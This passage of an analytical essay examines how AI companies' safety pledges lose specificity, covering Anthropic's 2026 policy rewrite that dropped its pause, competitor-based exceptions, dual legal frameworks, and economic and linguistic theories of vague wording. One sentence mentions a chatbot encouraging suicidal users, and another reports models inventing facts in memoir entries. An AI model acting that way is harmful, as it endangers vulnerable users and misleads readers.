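> Protecting our most capable models is central to everything we do. We are strengthening access controls across our frontier systems, with robust oversight and regular independent review. As the technology evolves, we will continue to refine our approach.

| Part | Original | Polished version |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The security team | "We" |
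| Does what | Requires two employees to approve downloads | Strengthens access controls |
| To which systems | The weights of all High models | "Frontier systems" |
| How much | Every download | No amount |
| By when | March 31, 2027 | No date |
| Under what conditions | One exception, during an outage | Nothing |
| With what evidence | A published count every quarter | A review, with no promise to publish it |
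| Who may change it | The board, with 30 days' notice | The company, whenever it likes |

A colleague who checked the new version for factual errors might well approve it, because most of it follows from the original. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model makes a fact more general one detail at a time, and each new statement must be true if the previous one was. Applied to a pledge, this could turn "two employees must approve every download" into "an employee must approve every download", then "we restrict downloads", then "we have access controls". This can improve a factual claim by replacing a specific error with a broader statement that is true. But each step in weakening a pledge gives the company more ways to comply, until it could do so just by requiring longer passwords.

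The example shows what a rewrite can lose, but not how often models lose it. No published study appears to have compared how specific people's and models' announcements are when both work from the same facts. Abdulhai and colleagues came closest, but they measured meaning, vocabulary and tone rather than specificity. Researchers could test this directly at little cost by giving press officers and several models the same fact sheet, asking each for an announcement, and counting how many of the eight parts each announcement included.

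Weixin Liang and colleagues cite research in which employers who used a model to draft a job advertisement may have received more applications but were less likely to hire anyone. This may be because the advertisements were more generic, but other explanations are possible, such as those employers being less serious about hiring.

### What the wording reveals about who wrote it

Readers often take stock phrases as a sign that a machine wrote the text. As an invented example, suppose companies use a model for half of all announcements, and "robust safeguards" appears in 20% of those and 10% of the rest. A reader who sees the phrase should then raise the estimated chance of machine help from 50% to 67%, which leaves a one-in-three chance that no model was used. Word counts are much more useful for estimating how many of half a million releases had machine help than for judging whether a particular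 one did.

Detection software examines more than a single phrase, but it also makes mistakes. Weixin Liang and colleagues note that some detectors have mistaken the work of non-native English writers for machine text. Their own method would have reported 2% to 3% machine text in press releases from before ChatGPT existed. A company can also avoid detection by heavily editing a draft, which may remain just as vague.

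People also wrote this way long before language models could help them, as Packard's remark about "sufficiency" shows. The models learned to write from human text, including many press releases, so they very likely picked up the style.

A company can also use a model to make a pledge more specific. *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting a sentence to be more specific, less specific or about the same, without changing its meaning or inventing facts. The researchers did not assume that a model's rewrite met those last two conditions just because the instructions included them. That caution is sensible, because a model cannot add the right deadline to a pledge unless someone has supplied it.

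A language model may make up facts it isn't given. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote autobiographical entries for 60 days of a real person's life, using only a prompt, sample entries and a quotation for each day. The entries for every sampled day failed a check against the records of that life. Companies normally have the facts about their own plans, so it is better to give the model those facts and ask it to list what is still missing.

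A company that publishes a pledge has made that pledge, even if a language model drafted it. Machine drafting mainly makes carelessness easier, because a busy manager can approve a smooth paragraph without noticing that a deadline is missing. It may also leave better evidence, because a court or regulator that obtained the prompts could see whether an employee gave the model a deadline that it dropped, never gave it one, or asked it to remove one.

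## Exceptions, revisions and second documents

AI companies' safety frameworks have exceptions, revisions and second documents that can weaken a pledge without changing its original wording, and these can matter more than a vague word in the pledge itself. A gym that promises a refund to new members who leave within 30 days could weaken its promise in the same three ways. A footnote might exclude anyone who joins in January, next year's terms might drop the refund, or the contract that members sign might not mention refunds.

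### Exceptions that depend on competitors

Exceptions are acceptable because a complete pledge states its conditions. An exception causes trouble when only the company can tell whether it applies.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines exceptions of this kind. Companies often measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, such as what people could already do with a search engine. At least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 indicated that they might use a competitor's model as the baseline. A company could then use a rival's weak safeguards to justify weakening its own.

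Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) puts its exception in a footnote on page 13, attached to the paragraph on who may change the policy. If another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The original 2023 exception was much narrower. It covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" behaving recklessly, and required Anthropic to consult governments first.

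OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a stricter version. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires. The change must not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. Outsiders could check the announcement, but they would have to trust OpenAI's estimate of the risk.

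Meta's exception is harder to notice because it is part of a definition. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means a model could not reach the threshold if an equally dangerous one already existed, since an attacker could use that one instead. Meta would not have to invoke an exception or announce anything. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

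The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If a terrorist can already get help from one model, refusing the same help on another may protect nobody. But a company has to make three difficult judgements before relying on this argument.

A company that relaxes its safeguards because of a rival's model has to know that the model is as dangerous as it seems. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, and it presumably knows less about other companies' models. The company also has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although companies keep some safeguards confidential. Finally, it has to show that relaxing its own safeguards would not add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt this even for terrorism, because an attacker might not know about the rival's model, or might do more harm by using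 both. The case for relaxing safeguards is weaker still for accidents. If one chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users, a second with the same fault will reach more of them.

Anthropic never used its footnote. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy instead.

### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic built its earlier policy on if-then rules. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), or stop until it could. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, removed most of that structure.

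| Subject | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Overall promise | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models unless safeguards "keep risks below acceptable levels" | A "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks" |
| If safeguards are not ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented" the required security | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in two situations that depend on competitors |
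| Security against theft by foreign governments | Required once AI dramatically accelerates AI progress | Recommended to the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Plans for better safeguards | Requirements tied to capability thresholds | A published roadmap of goals that "are not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Summaries of safety reports when Anthropic deploys a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
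| Who may change the policy | The chief executive and a safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them | The same |
| Unclear wording | The chief executive or safety officer decides, and Anthropic will "aim to clarify the ambiguity" in its next update | The safety officer decides |

Anthropic will still delay a very capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this reverses the earlier approach, in which Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if others were careless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if others are careful or far behind. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

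The old promise was less exact than its reputation suggests. It specified what would happen if Anthropic fell short, but did not define what counted as falling short. It gave no figure for "acceptable levels", and Anthropic had not yet defined the ASL-4 safeguards that the next thresholds would require.

According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

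Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a much longer account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted the policies to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, and he thinks they did when the goal was within reach. For example, Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, partly because the policy required it. The next goals included protecting models from theft by governments, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without something like a pause, possibly for years.

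He also doubted that a pause would alarm anyone into acting. More than nine months after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but it could not show that the risk was low either. He expected this "grey zone" to last a long time and thought a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

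His most revealing reason is that declaring a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But his account shows how a firm rule to pause once a model is too capable can shift the argument to whether the model is that capable. The evidence on that question is often uncertain, and the company is the judge.

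Anthropic (2026) had described such a case on its policy updates page two weeks before the rewrite. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the model's risks, not a pause, and Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Version 3.0 then dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. This fits both Karnofsky's explanation and the suspicion that companies move thresholds as they approach them.

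### What the critics answered

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Another argued that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Others said that people had relied on the promise, even when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specific examples. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding.

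The critics are right that a promise is weak if its maker can withdraw it whenever keeping it becomes burdensome. But boards can amend almost any company policy, so it is too strict to say that a revisable promise is no commitment. Until February 2026, Anthropic would have broken its word by training a model that the policy required it to pause. To avoid this, it had to get the board's approval for a policy change and publish the change before it took effect. That is a real constraint, though a much weaker one than the employees had apparently described.

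Anthropic could have responded to the pressure on thresholds without dropping the pause, by letting an outside body judge whether a model had crossed them. That would have taken the decision away from the people with the most to lose, but it would not have answered Karnofsky's other objection, that pausing alone would do more harm than good.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they think it is better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise nobody expects it to honour. If Anthropic had kept its commitment to pause and relied on the footnote, it would also have been tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. But they note that if a company reports that the risk is unacceptable and carries on regardless, the report will not have the effect a pause would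 have had. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

By July 2026, the problem extended beyond Anthropic. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Many of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, but readers can check the finding against the published versions of the commitments.

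### Revisions that readers can see

An open revision has an advantage over unclear wording because readers can see what changed. They can compare Anthropic's two policies, notice that the pause is gone, and read the company's reasons and disagree with them. OpenAI can apply a lower standard for "sufficiently minimize" next year without changing the text, which would leave readers with no revision to examine.

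An open revision can also repair unclear wording. Version 3.0 set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this might mean doubling the progress of AI itself or doubling researchers' productivity. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.1, which says that it means the first. (Version 3.1 also states that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. That is a permission, so Anthropic cannot break it.)

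Readers can miss a change even when a company publishes it. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It disclosed this in the change log at the back of the policy, but not in the summary on its website, which describes the changes as "minor updates". In May 2025 Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. It called this a "minor revision", and eight days later it announced that the ASL-3 safeguards were in force. Karnofsky writes that people had disagreed about whether the standard was meant to stop Anthropic's own technical staff, so the edit may have settled an honest confusion, but it is still reasonable to question a company that narrows a standard just before having to meet it.

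Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for most recent versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It lists none for version 3.0, but a redline might not have helped much there because Anthropic rewrote nearly everything. The Midas Project, an outside group, also tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, and apparent violations of them, on a public dashboard called Watchtower. Such tracking has to continue because Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 8, 2026, less than five months after version 3.0.

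### Which document the law enforces

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework for legal purposes. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under it, so a company's choice of document determines which commitments the law requires it to keep.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that the company praised the law for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, Anthropic openly abandoned the pause, which was in the voluntary policy it had kept separate from the framework.

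Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the legal document "significantly thinner" than the voluntary one because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards. Her claim is plausible, but her article doesn't establish it because it quotes none of the document's clauses. Anthropic does confirm that it uses two sets of documents, writing in version 3.0 that it would handle legal requirements beyond the policy "through separate documents". Some of the difference Gallagher describes must also have disappeared in February, when Anthropic removed much of what had made the voluntary policy stricter.

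OpenAI's two documents are easier to compare. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) on May 28, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. But the new document states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for California's purposes. The Midas Project had based its SB 53 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on the Preparedness Framework. A similar complaint today would have to start with the FGF.

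That document gives less detail on the points where the complaint needed it. OpenAI kept several capability thresholds in nearly the same words but did not list the safeguards each one requires. Instead, it promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it will not deploy a model with unacceptable risks unless further measures "sufficiently minimize" them. The legal document has no equivalent of the disputed requirement for safeguards against misalignment. It also contains no exception for competitors' behaviour, but OpenAI would have little need for one with so few fixed safeguards.

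In other respects, the legal document is stricter. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It adds manipulation of the public as a category, names the legal entities responsible for compliance, and requires a review at least every 12 months. OpenAI must also publish and justify material changes within 30 days, although it can make them before telling the public.

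Companies can have ordinary reasons for keeping two documents. Laws define their terms differently from companies, and a company may be more willing to promise extra precautions if a state cannot fine it for missing them. But readers need to know which promises a state can enforce, and OpenAI has not made this entirely clear. It writes that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. A regulator could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the legal framework, while OpenAI could answer that it was only telling readers where to find more information.

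## Why organisations write vaguely

OpenAI could have said in one sentence whether that appendix belongs to its legal framework. Writers often leave out sentences like this, and scholars of communication, psychologists, lawyers and economists explain the habit differently. Only some of their explanations involve an intent to mislead, and they predict vague wording in different places.

### Keeping people with different aims together

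The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that clarity is "not a sensible standard" for judging how well an organisation communicates. People in organisations have several goals, some of which conflict, and Eisenberg thought loose wording could help them work together anyway. He called this strategic ambiguity, a term that covers vagueness as well as ambiguity in the strict sense.

In "Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication" (1984), Eric Eisenberg described three uses of deliberate vagueness. It promotes "unified diversity", in which people agree on a phrase while reading it differently. It makes change easier, because a new policy can often fit under the old words. It also strengthens whatever opinion readers already have of the speaker, which helps people in privileged positions stay there. For example, readers who trust an AI company will take "robust safeguards"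 to mean strict ones, while those who distrust it will take the phrase to mean nothing.

Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) define strategic ambiguity more narrowly, as ambiguity in communicating goals. This definition suits AI companies because a vague goal does little harm. A safety researcher and a sales manager can both work towards "responsible" releases for years without agreeing on what the word means. But if the rule about who may stop a release is equally vague, they will discover their disagreement in the week of a launch.

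*The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) found that vague wording both helped and harmed one cooperative. Loose bylaws let the members reinterpret their goals and make the changes they needed to become solvent, but loose job descriptions made key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis. A single cooperative is limited evidence, but it suggests that vagueness does much less harm in a safety framework's opening page than in its approval procedure.

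Unified diversity also assumes that people are free to act on their own interpretation. The Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* summarises a 1996 case study of a small design company that questioned this assumption, because employees may not feel able to contradict a manager. If so, the manager's view prevails even though the wording appears to allow others.

If Eisenberg is right, wording should get vaguer as more parties have to agree on it. The eight-company cryptography statement and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter both fit this prediction.

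### Deniability

*The logic of indirect speech*, by Pinker, Nowak and Lee, starts with a driver whom a police officer has stopped for running a red light. The driver wants to offer a bribe but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. He can say nothing, offer money openly, or hint ("maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here").

Suppose a ticket costs $200, the bribe $50, and an arrest for bribery $5,000. These figures are invented, but the structure is theirs.

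| What the driver does | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost if half of officers are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Offers a bribe openly | $50 | $5,000 | $2,525 |
| Hints | $50 | $200 | $125 |

An open offer is better for the driver than silence only if fewer than about 3% of officers are honest ((200 − 50) / (5,000 − 50)). A hint is better than either here, but only because a corrupt officer can act on a guess while an honest one needs proof. Innocent drivers make similar remarks, and a failed arrest has serious consequences. If both kinds of officer responded to hints in the same way, the driver would do best either to stay silent or to offer the money openly.

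A company that publishes a pledge also has a mixed audience. Customers, investors and job applicants can act on a reassuring impression, while a regulator has to prove a breach. "We apply appropriate safeguards" may win over the first group without giving the second a case. (The comparison is not exact. The driver hides an improper offer behind innocent words, whereas the company would be hiding the lack of a promise behind words that sound like one.)

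This theory predicts that wording becomes less direct as the penalty for being caught out rises. OpenAI's legal framework fits this prediction only partly, because it is looser than the voluntary one on safeguards but stricter on several other points. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, add that speakers want deniability when they can't tell whether the hearer is cooperative or antagonistic. If so, we would expect a company to write more plainly in a memo to its own engineers than in a blog post.

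People also hint when nobody is fooled. Pinker and colleagues explain this with common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, the crowd can already see that the emperor is naked. Once the boy says so aloud, they all know that the others know, and they can no longer pretend otherwise. Anthropic's announcement that it was dropping its commitment to pause had a somewhat similar effect. Some observers had never expected it to pause, but the announcement provoked an argument that their doubts alone had not.

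The same vague sentence can give an organisation deniability and express honest doubt. *They are always ambiguous when they don't know* (2023) lists ease of denial among the benefits of strategic ambiguity, while the remark in its title describes people who are vague because they cannot foresee the outcome.

### Vague contracts between careful parties

Deniability can't easily explain vague wording that both sides have paid lawyers to negotiate. When one company agrees to buy another, the contract usually lets the buyer walk away if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale closes. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, ask why the parties don't replace "material" with a number, since numbers are easy to find. One $2.65 billion acquisition, for example, required the target to show annual earnings of at least $255 million, on a standard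 measure. Commentators predicted more such clauses after the attacks of September 2001 and again after the financial crisis of 2008, but the parties mostly kept the vague wording.

Several of the reasons the article discusses could apply to AI companies. Vague terms are quicker to draft. The people who draft them may not have to deal with the consequences, since a banker gets paid when the deal is signed and a manager may have left before any dispute. A lawyer who departs from the usual wording risks blame if the new wording fails and gets little credit if it works. A party that asks for more detail may seem to expect trouble.

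Choi and Triantis do not think these reasons are enough to explain vague wording. The same parties negotiate exact fees for cancelling a deal, so they are willing to discuss its failure. Choi and Triantis argue instead that the cost of going to court can be useful.

Suppose a buyer walks away and the seller could win $100 million by suing. A lawsuit costs the seller $40 million, and courts decide such cases correctly 70% of the time (again, invented figures). A seller who is in the right expects to gain 70 − 40 = $30 million and sues, while a seller who is in the wrong expects 30 − 40 = −$10 million and doesn't. The expense therefore discourages bad cases, even though courts make many mistakes. A limit on the target's share price would be cheap to enforce, but the price can fall for reasons unrelated to the target, and each side would then enforce the limit whether or not it deserved to win.

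This argument is the best defence of vague terms in the literature, but it depends on conditions that most AI pledges lack. Somebody must be able to sue and have enough at stake to do so, and an outside judge must be right more often than not. When a company writes "sufficiently minimize" and also decides what is sufficient, it gets the flexibility of a vague term with no outside judge to review its decisions. The public also hasn't agreed to the vague term, whereas the other party to a contract has, and may have obtained a better price for it.

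Lawyers list good and bad reasons for vague wording together. In *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, Thomas (2023) first recommends a vague term if it would provide "a material strategic advantage", and later recommends one if a precise term would contain material errors or let the other side get around the rules. A lawyer could choose "reasonable" for either reason, and a reader of the contract could not tell which.

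### How much a biased company can tell its readers

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who tries to influence a receiver using only words. Economists call this cheap talk because it takes no money or effort and binds nobody. The model shows that even honest-minded parties will communicate imprecisely if their interests differ slightly.

Let t be how safe a new model is, from 0 (disastrous to release) to 1 (almost no risk). The company knows t. Its readers at first consider every value equally likely. After reading the announcement, they form an estimate, y, which they want to match t, so their loss is (y − t)². The company wants them to think the model is safer than it is by an amount b, the bias, so its loss is (y − t − b)².

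A company that wants its model to look better than it is cannot keep reporting exact figures honestly. If readers believed every figure, a company that wanted its model rated 0.1 too high would announce 0.6 when the true figure was 0.5. Readers know about this bias, so they would stop believing the figures.

A less precise announcement can still be credible. Suppose the company says only "low" when t is below a split point s and "high" when t is above it. Readers who hear "low" know that t lies between 0 and s, so their best estimate is the midpoint, s/2. If they hear "high", their best estimate is (s + 1)/2.

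For this to last, a company whose model is exactly at s must not care which word it uses. If it preferred "high", companies with slightly less safe models would prefer it too, and the words would lose their meaning. At s, the company would like readers to estimate s + b. It dislikes errors in both directions equally, so s + b has to be halfway between the two estimates:

s + b = ½ × [s/2 + (s + 1)/2] = s/2 + 1/4

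Subtracting s/2 and b from both sides gives s/2 = 1/4 − b, and so

s = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, a company wants readers to estimate 0.1 above the true value, and the split between "low" and "high" is at 0.3. Readers estimate 0.15 when they hear "low" and 0.65 when they hear "high". A company whose model is at 0.25 wants an estimate of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". At a bias of 0.25, the split reaches 0, so there is no low group and readers learn nothing from the announcement.

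More messages are possible if the bias is smaller. Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, gives the condition for N messages as N(N − 1) × 2b < 1. The table shows the most informative outcome for each bias. (There is always another outcome in which readers ignore everything the company says.)

| Bias | Messages | Range of safety each one covers | Readers' estimates | Average squared error |
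|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

Good news is always the least precise. With a bias of 0.1, a company would say "our model is safe to release" of anything from 0.3 to 1, while "we have found serious problems" would cover only the range below 0.3, which is less than half as wide. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that this asymmetry deters exaggeration, because a company just below 0.3 that sent the high message would get an estimate even higher than it wants.

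The company is telling the truth when it says "high", and its readers interpret the word correctly on average. Their distrust also hurts the company, whose average loss at a bias of 0.1 is 0.041, compared with 0.010 if it could guarantee that it always announced the exact figure. So even a company that wants to look safer than it is could gain by letting outside auditors confirm its results.

Readers of real announcements don't know b. They can also check some statements, and a different kind of theoretical model fits those cases better. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, a sceptical reader has reason to suspect that a missing test result is bad. Also, t describes a fact about an AI model, whereas a pledge is about what a company will do. Applying the calculation to a pledge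 would require t to stand for how strict the company really intends to be.

### Lipman's objection

Neither message in that example is vague. "Above 0.3" leaves out a lot, but it has no borderline cases. *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025) illustrates this distinction with height. "Over six feet" is less informative than "six foot two", but both are precise, while "tall" is vague.

He also argues that, in standard models, a vague language is never better than a precise one when speaker and listener want the same thing. In his example, someone has to collect a stranger, Mr X, from an airport and can be given only one of two words to describe his height. The best system is for the speaker to use one word if Mr X is above the median height and the other if he is below, and for the listener to approach the tallest or the shortest person accordingly. With three people waiting, this finds him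 58% of the time, against 33% for a blind guess. Using the words less consistently could not improve on that.

The full abstract of Lipman's paper is "I don't know." He thinks vagueness obviously helps people and that the models are missing something.

His objection limits what the cheap-talk model can explain about AI companies. A conflict of interest may be why a company publishes a crude summary instead of detailed results. It doesn't explain why the company writes "robust safeguards" instead of "safeguards that stopped at least 30 of 100 attacks". Both are uninformative, but a critic could prove the second one false. Deniability is one possible reason to prefer the first. (Lipman deliberately set conflicts of interest aside, and he cites work in which noisy messages help parties whose aims differ.)

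Vague wording can also be innocent, because it sometimes conveys what a speaker believes more accurately than a precise range. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) describes a speaker estimating how many people attended an event. She thinks 40 is most likely (64%), gives 30 and 50 a 16% chance each, and thinks 10, 20, 60 and 70 are barely possible (1% each). If she says "between 10 and 70", her listener will treat all seven numbers as equally likely. If she says "around 40", he will correctly infer that 40 is the most likely and that numbers further from it are less likely. On a standard measure of how far his beliefs are from hers, where 0 is a perfect match, "around 40" scores 0.65 and the precise range scores 0.89.

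"Around the middle of 2027" can be more informative than "between January and December 2027". This argument for vague wording does little to justify "robust" or "sufficient", because those words give the reader no number to start from. Lipman replies that the speaker could state her probabilities. Égré and Spector left that option out of their comparison because such sentences are cumbersome. That is a fair point about conversation, but a company that spends months on a safety framework has time to write "we think there is a 70% chance of finishing by June".

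### Honest reasons for flexible wording

Some safety questions have no accepted answer yet, and people writing a framework cannot anticipate every case. Contract writers handle this with phrases such as "with all due speed". Lipman suggests that people may avoid exact terms for fear of being trapped by them in circumstances they cannot yet imagine. If an AI company had promised in 2023 to test every "chatbot", the promise might not have covered the agents that came later.

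Precise rules also go out of date. According to Gallagher, Dean Ball argues that the AI law SB 53 may be better for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher thinks he is probably right that policymakers should not write technical standards, but she objects to letting companies write the standards they have to meet. She points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

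Ball's argument is stronger for laws than for companies' own pledges. A legislature may take years to correct an outdated figure, but a company can update its own policy within weeks, as Anthropic has. A company can therefore use a precise figure and replace it when it stops making sense, provided it shows readers the change.

A company can also combine vague and precise wording. Thomas suggests that a vague term may need precise illustrations where a precise term would cause errors. Google, for instance, could have kept the word "material" and given one example of a rise in scores that would count as material.

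Finally, text can become vague because many people edit it. Suppose an engineer writes "we will finish the tests by March 31". A lawyer changes "will" to "aim to" in case a supplier is late. A product manager, who doesn't want to reveal a launch date, changes "by March 31" to "before release". A press officer adds "rigorous". Each change has an honest reason, and nobody meant to remove the commitment, but the published sentence is "we aim to finish rigorous tests before release".

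Commercial pressure can influence such edits without anyone planning it. Karnofsky felt this pressure when judging whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold, and the lawyer and the product manager may feel it too. Gallagher likewise thinks that safety commitments in general give way because of how the system works, not because the people in it are negligent.

### Signs that favour one explanation

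One sign of whether vague wording is deliberate is who benefits from it, since careless wording should sometimes hurt the company. If a framework had eight ambiguous sentences and the company's reading of each one favoured the company, chance would be a poor explanation, because a fair coin has only a 1 in 256 chance of landing heads eight times in a row. The reader has to collect the sentences before any dispute, because critics tend to notice the ones that help the company. OpenAI's framework has at least one ambiguous sentence that doesn't help the company, which makes a planned loophole less likely. That sentence, in the framework's second table, seems to require a misalignment report for every High model.

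How a company responds to questions can also suggest why its wording is vague. Writers who were careless or genuinely unsure have little reason to avoid questions. If the wording was kept vague so that people who disagree could all accept it, employees may give different answers when asked separately. A company that wants deniability has a reason to answer a related question instead of the one asked. Google's answers about Deep Think changed, which could mean that it was being evasive or that its press office didn't have the facts. A hypothetical question, such as "How large an increase would count as material?", would be harder to sidestep.

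The timing of a clarification is probably the most useful sign of why the wording was vague, because anyone can check it. Anthropic clarified its threshold for faster AI progress before any launch is known to have depended on it, whereas OpenAI and Google addressed their disputed wording only once it mattered. This doesn't prove a motive, but a company that clarifies its wording early can't later pick the reading that suits it.

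Anthropic and OpenAI can still define when a system counts as migrated under their cryptography pledge. If they do so in January 2027, they will be setting a test they might fail, but if they wait until July, they will already know the result.

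## Measuring how specific pledges are and whether they are kept

Readers can check in July 2027 whether the cryptography pledge was kept. Researchers who want to compare many companies need a scoring scheme, and they have to choose between scoring how exactly a company worded its pledges and scoring whether it kept them. The two scores are easy to confuse because both are percentages, but a company can score 100% for exact wording without keeping any of its pledges.

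### Scoring the text of twelve frameworks

The most detailed study of wording is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. It scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

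Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. Comparing companies with each other is more useful than judging them against that standard. A company that copied its competitors' best-scoring clause on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. The researchers call this score the peer ceiling.

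| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% |

These gaps help to separate honest uncertainty from other explanations for vague wording. No company does well at analysing risks, which includes saying how much risk is acceptable, and the researchers suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. In governance, by contrast, banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and a company needs no new science to write down who can stop a release. Uncertainty is therefore a weak excuse for a framework that leaves this out. The company may be evasive or careless or, more simply, may have a rule that it hasn't published.

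### How one clause got 25%

One criterion is whether a company has defined its risk thresholds in numbers. Under Amazon's framework, a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives a non-expert "material uplift" beyond what other public tools offer. The threshold for cyberattacks uses the same phrase. Amazon explains that researchers can measure uplift in a controlled trial by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, but it does not say how large a difference would be material.

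Stelling and colleagues gave this 25%. They credited Amazon with choosing something measurable but marked it down for not saying what measurement would count. That seems fair. OpenAI also got 25%, even though it had put a figure on one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement. The criterion covers all of a company's risks, and most of OpenAI's other thresholds have no figure, which probably explains the tie. Still, a reader who saw only the scores could not tell that only OpenAI had published a number.

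The weighting dilutes the difference further. This criterion makes up 45% of the score for risk thresholds, which makes up 30% of a larger section, which makes up 65% of risk analysis, which is a quarter of the total:

0.45 × 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.022

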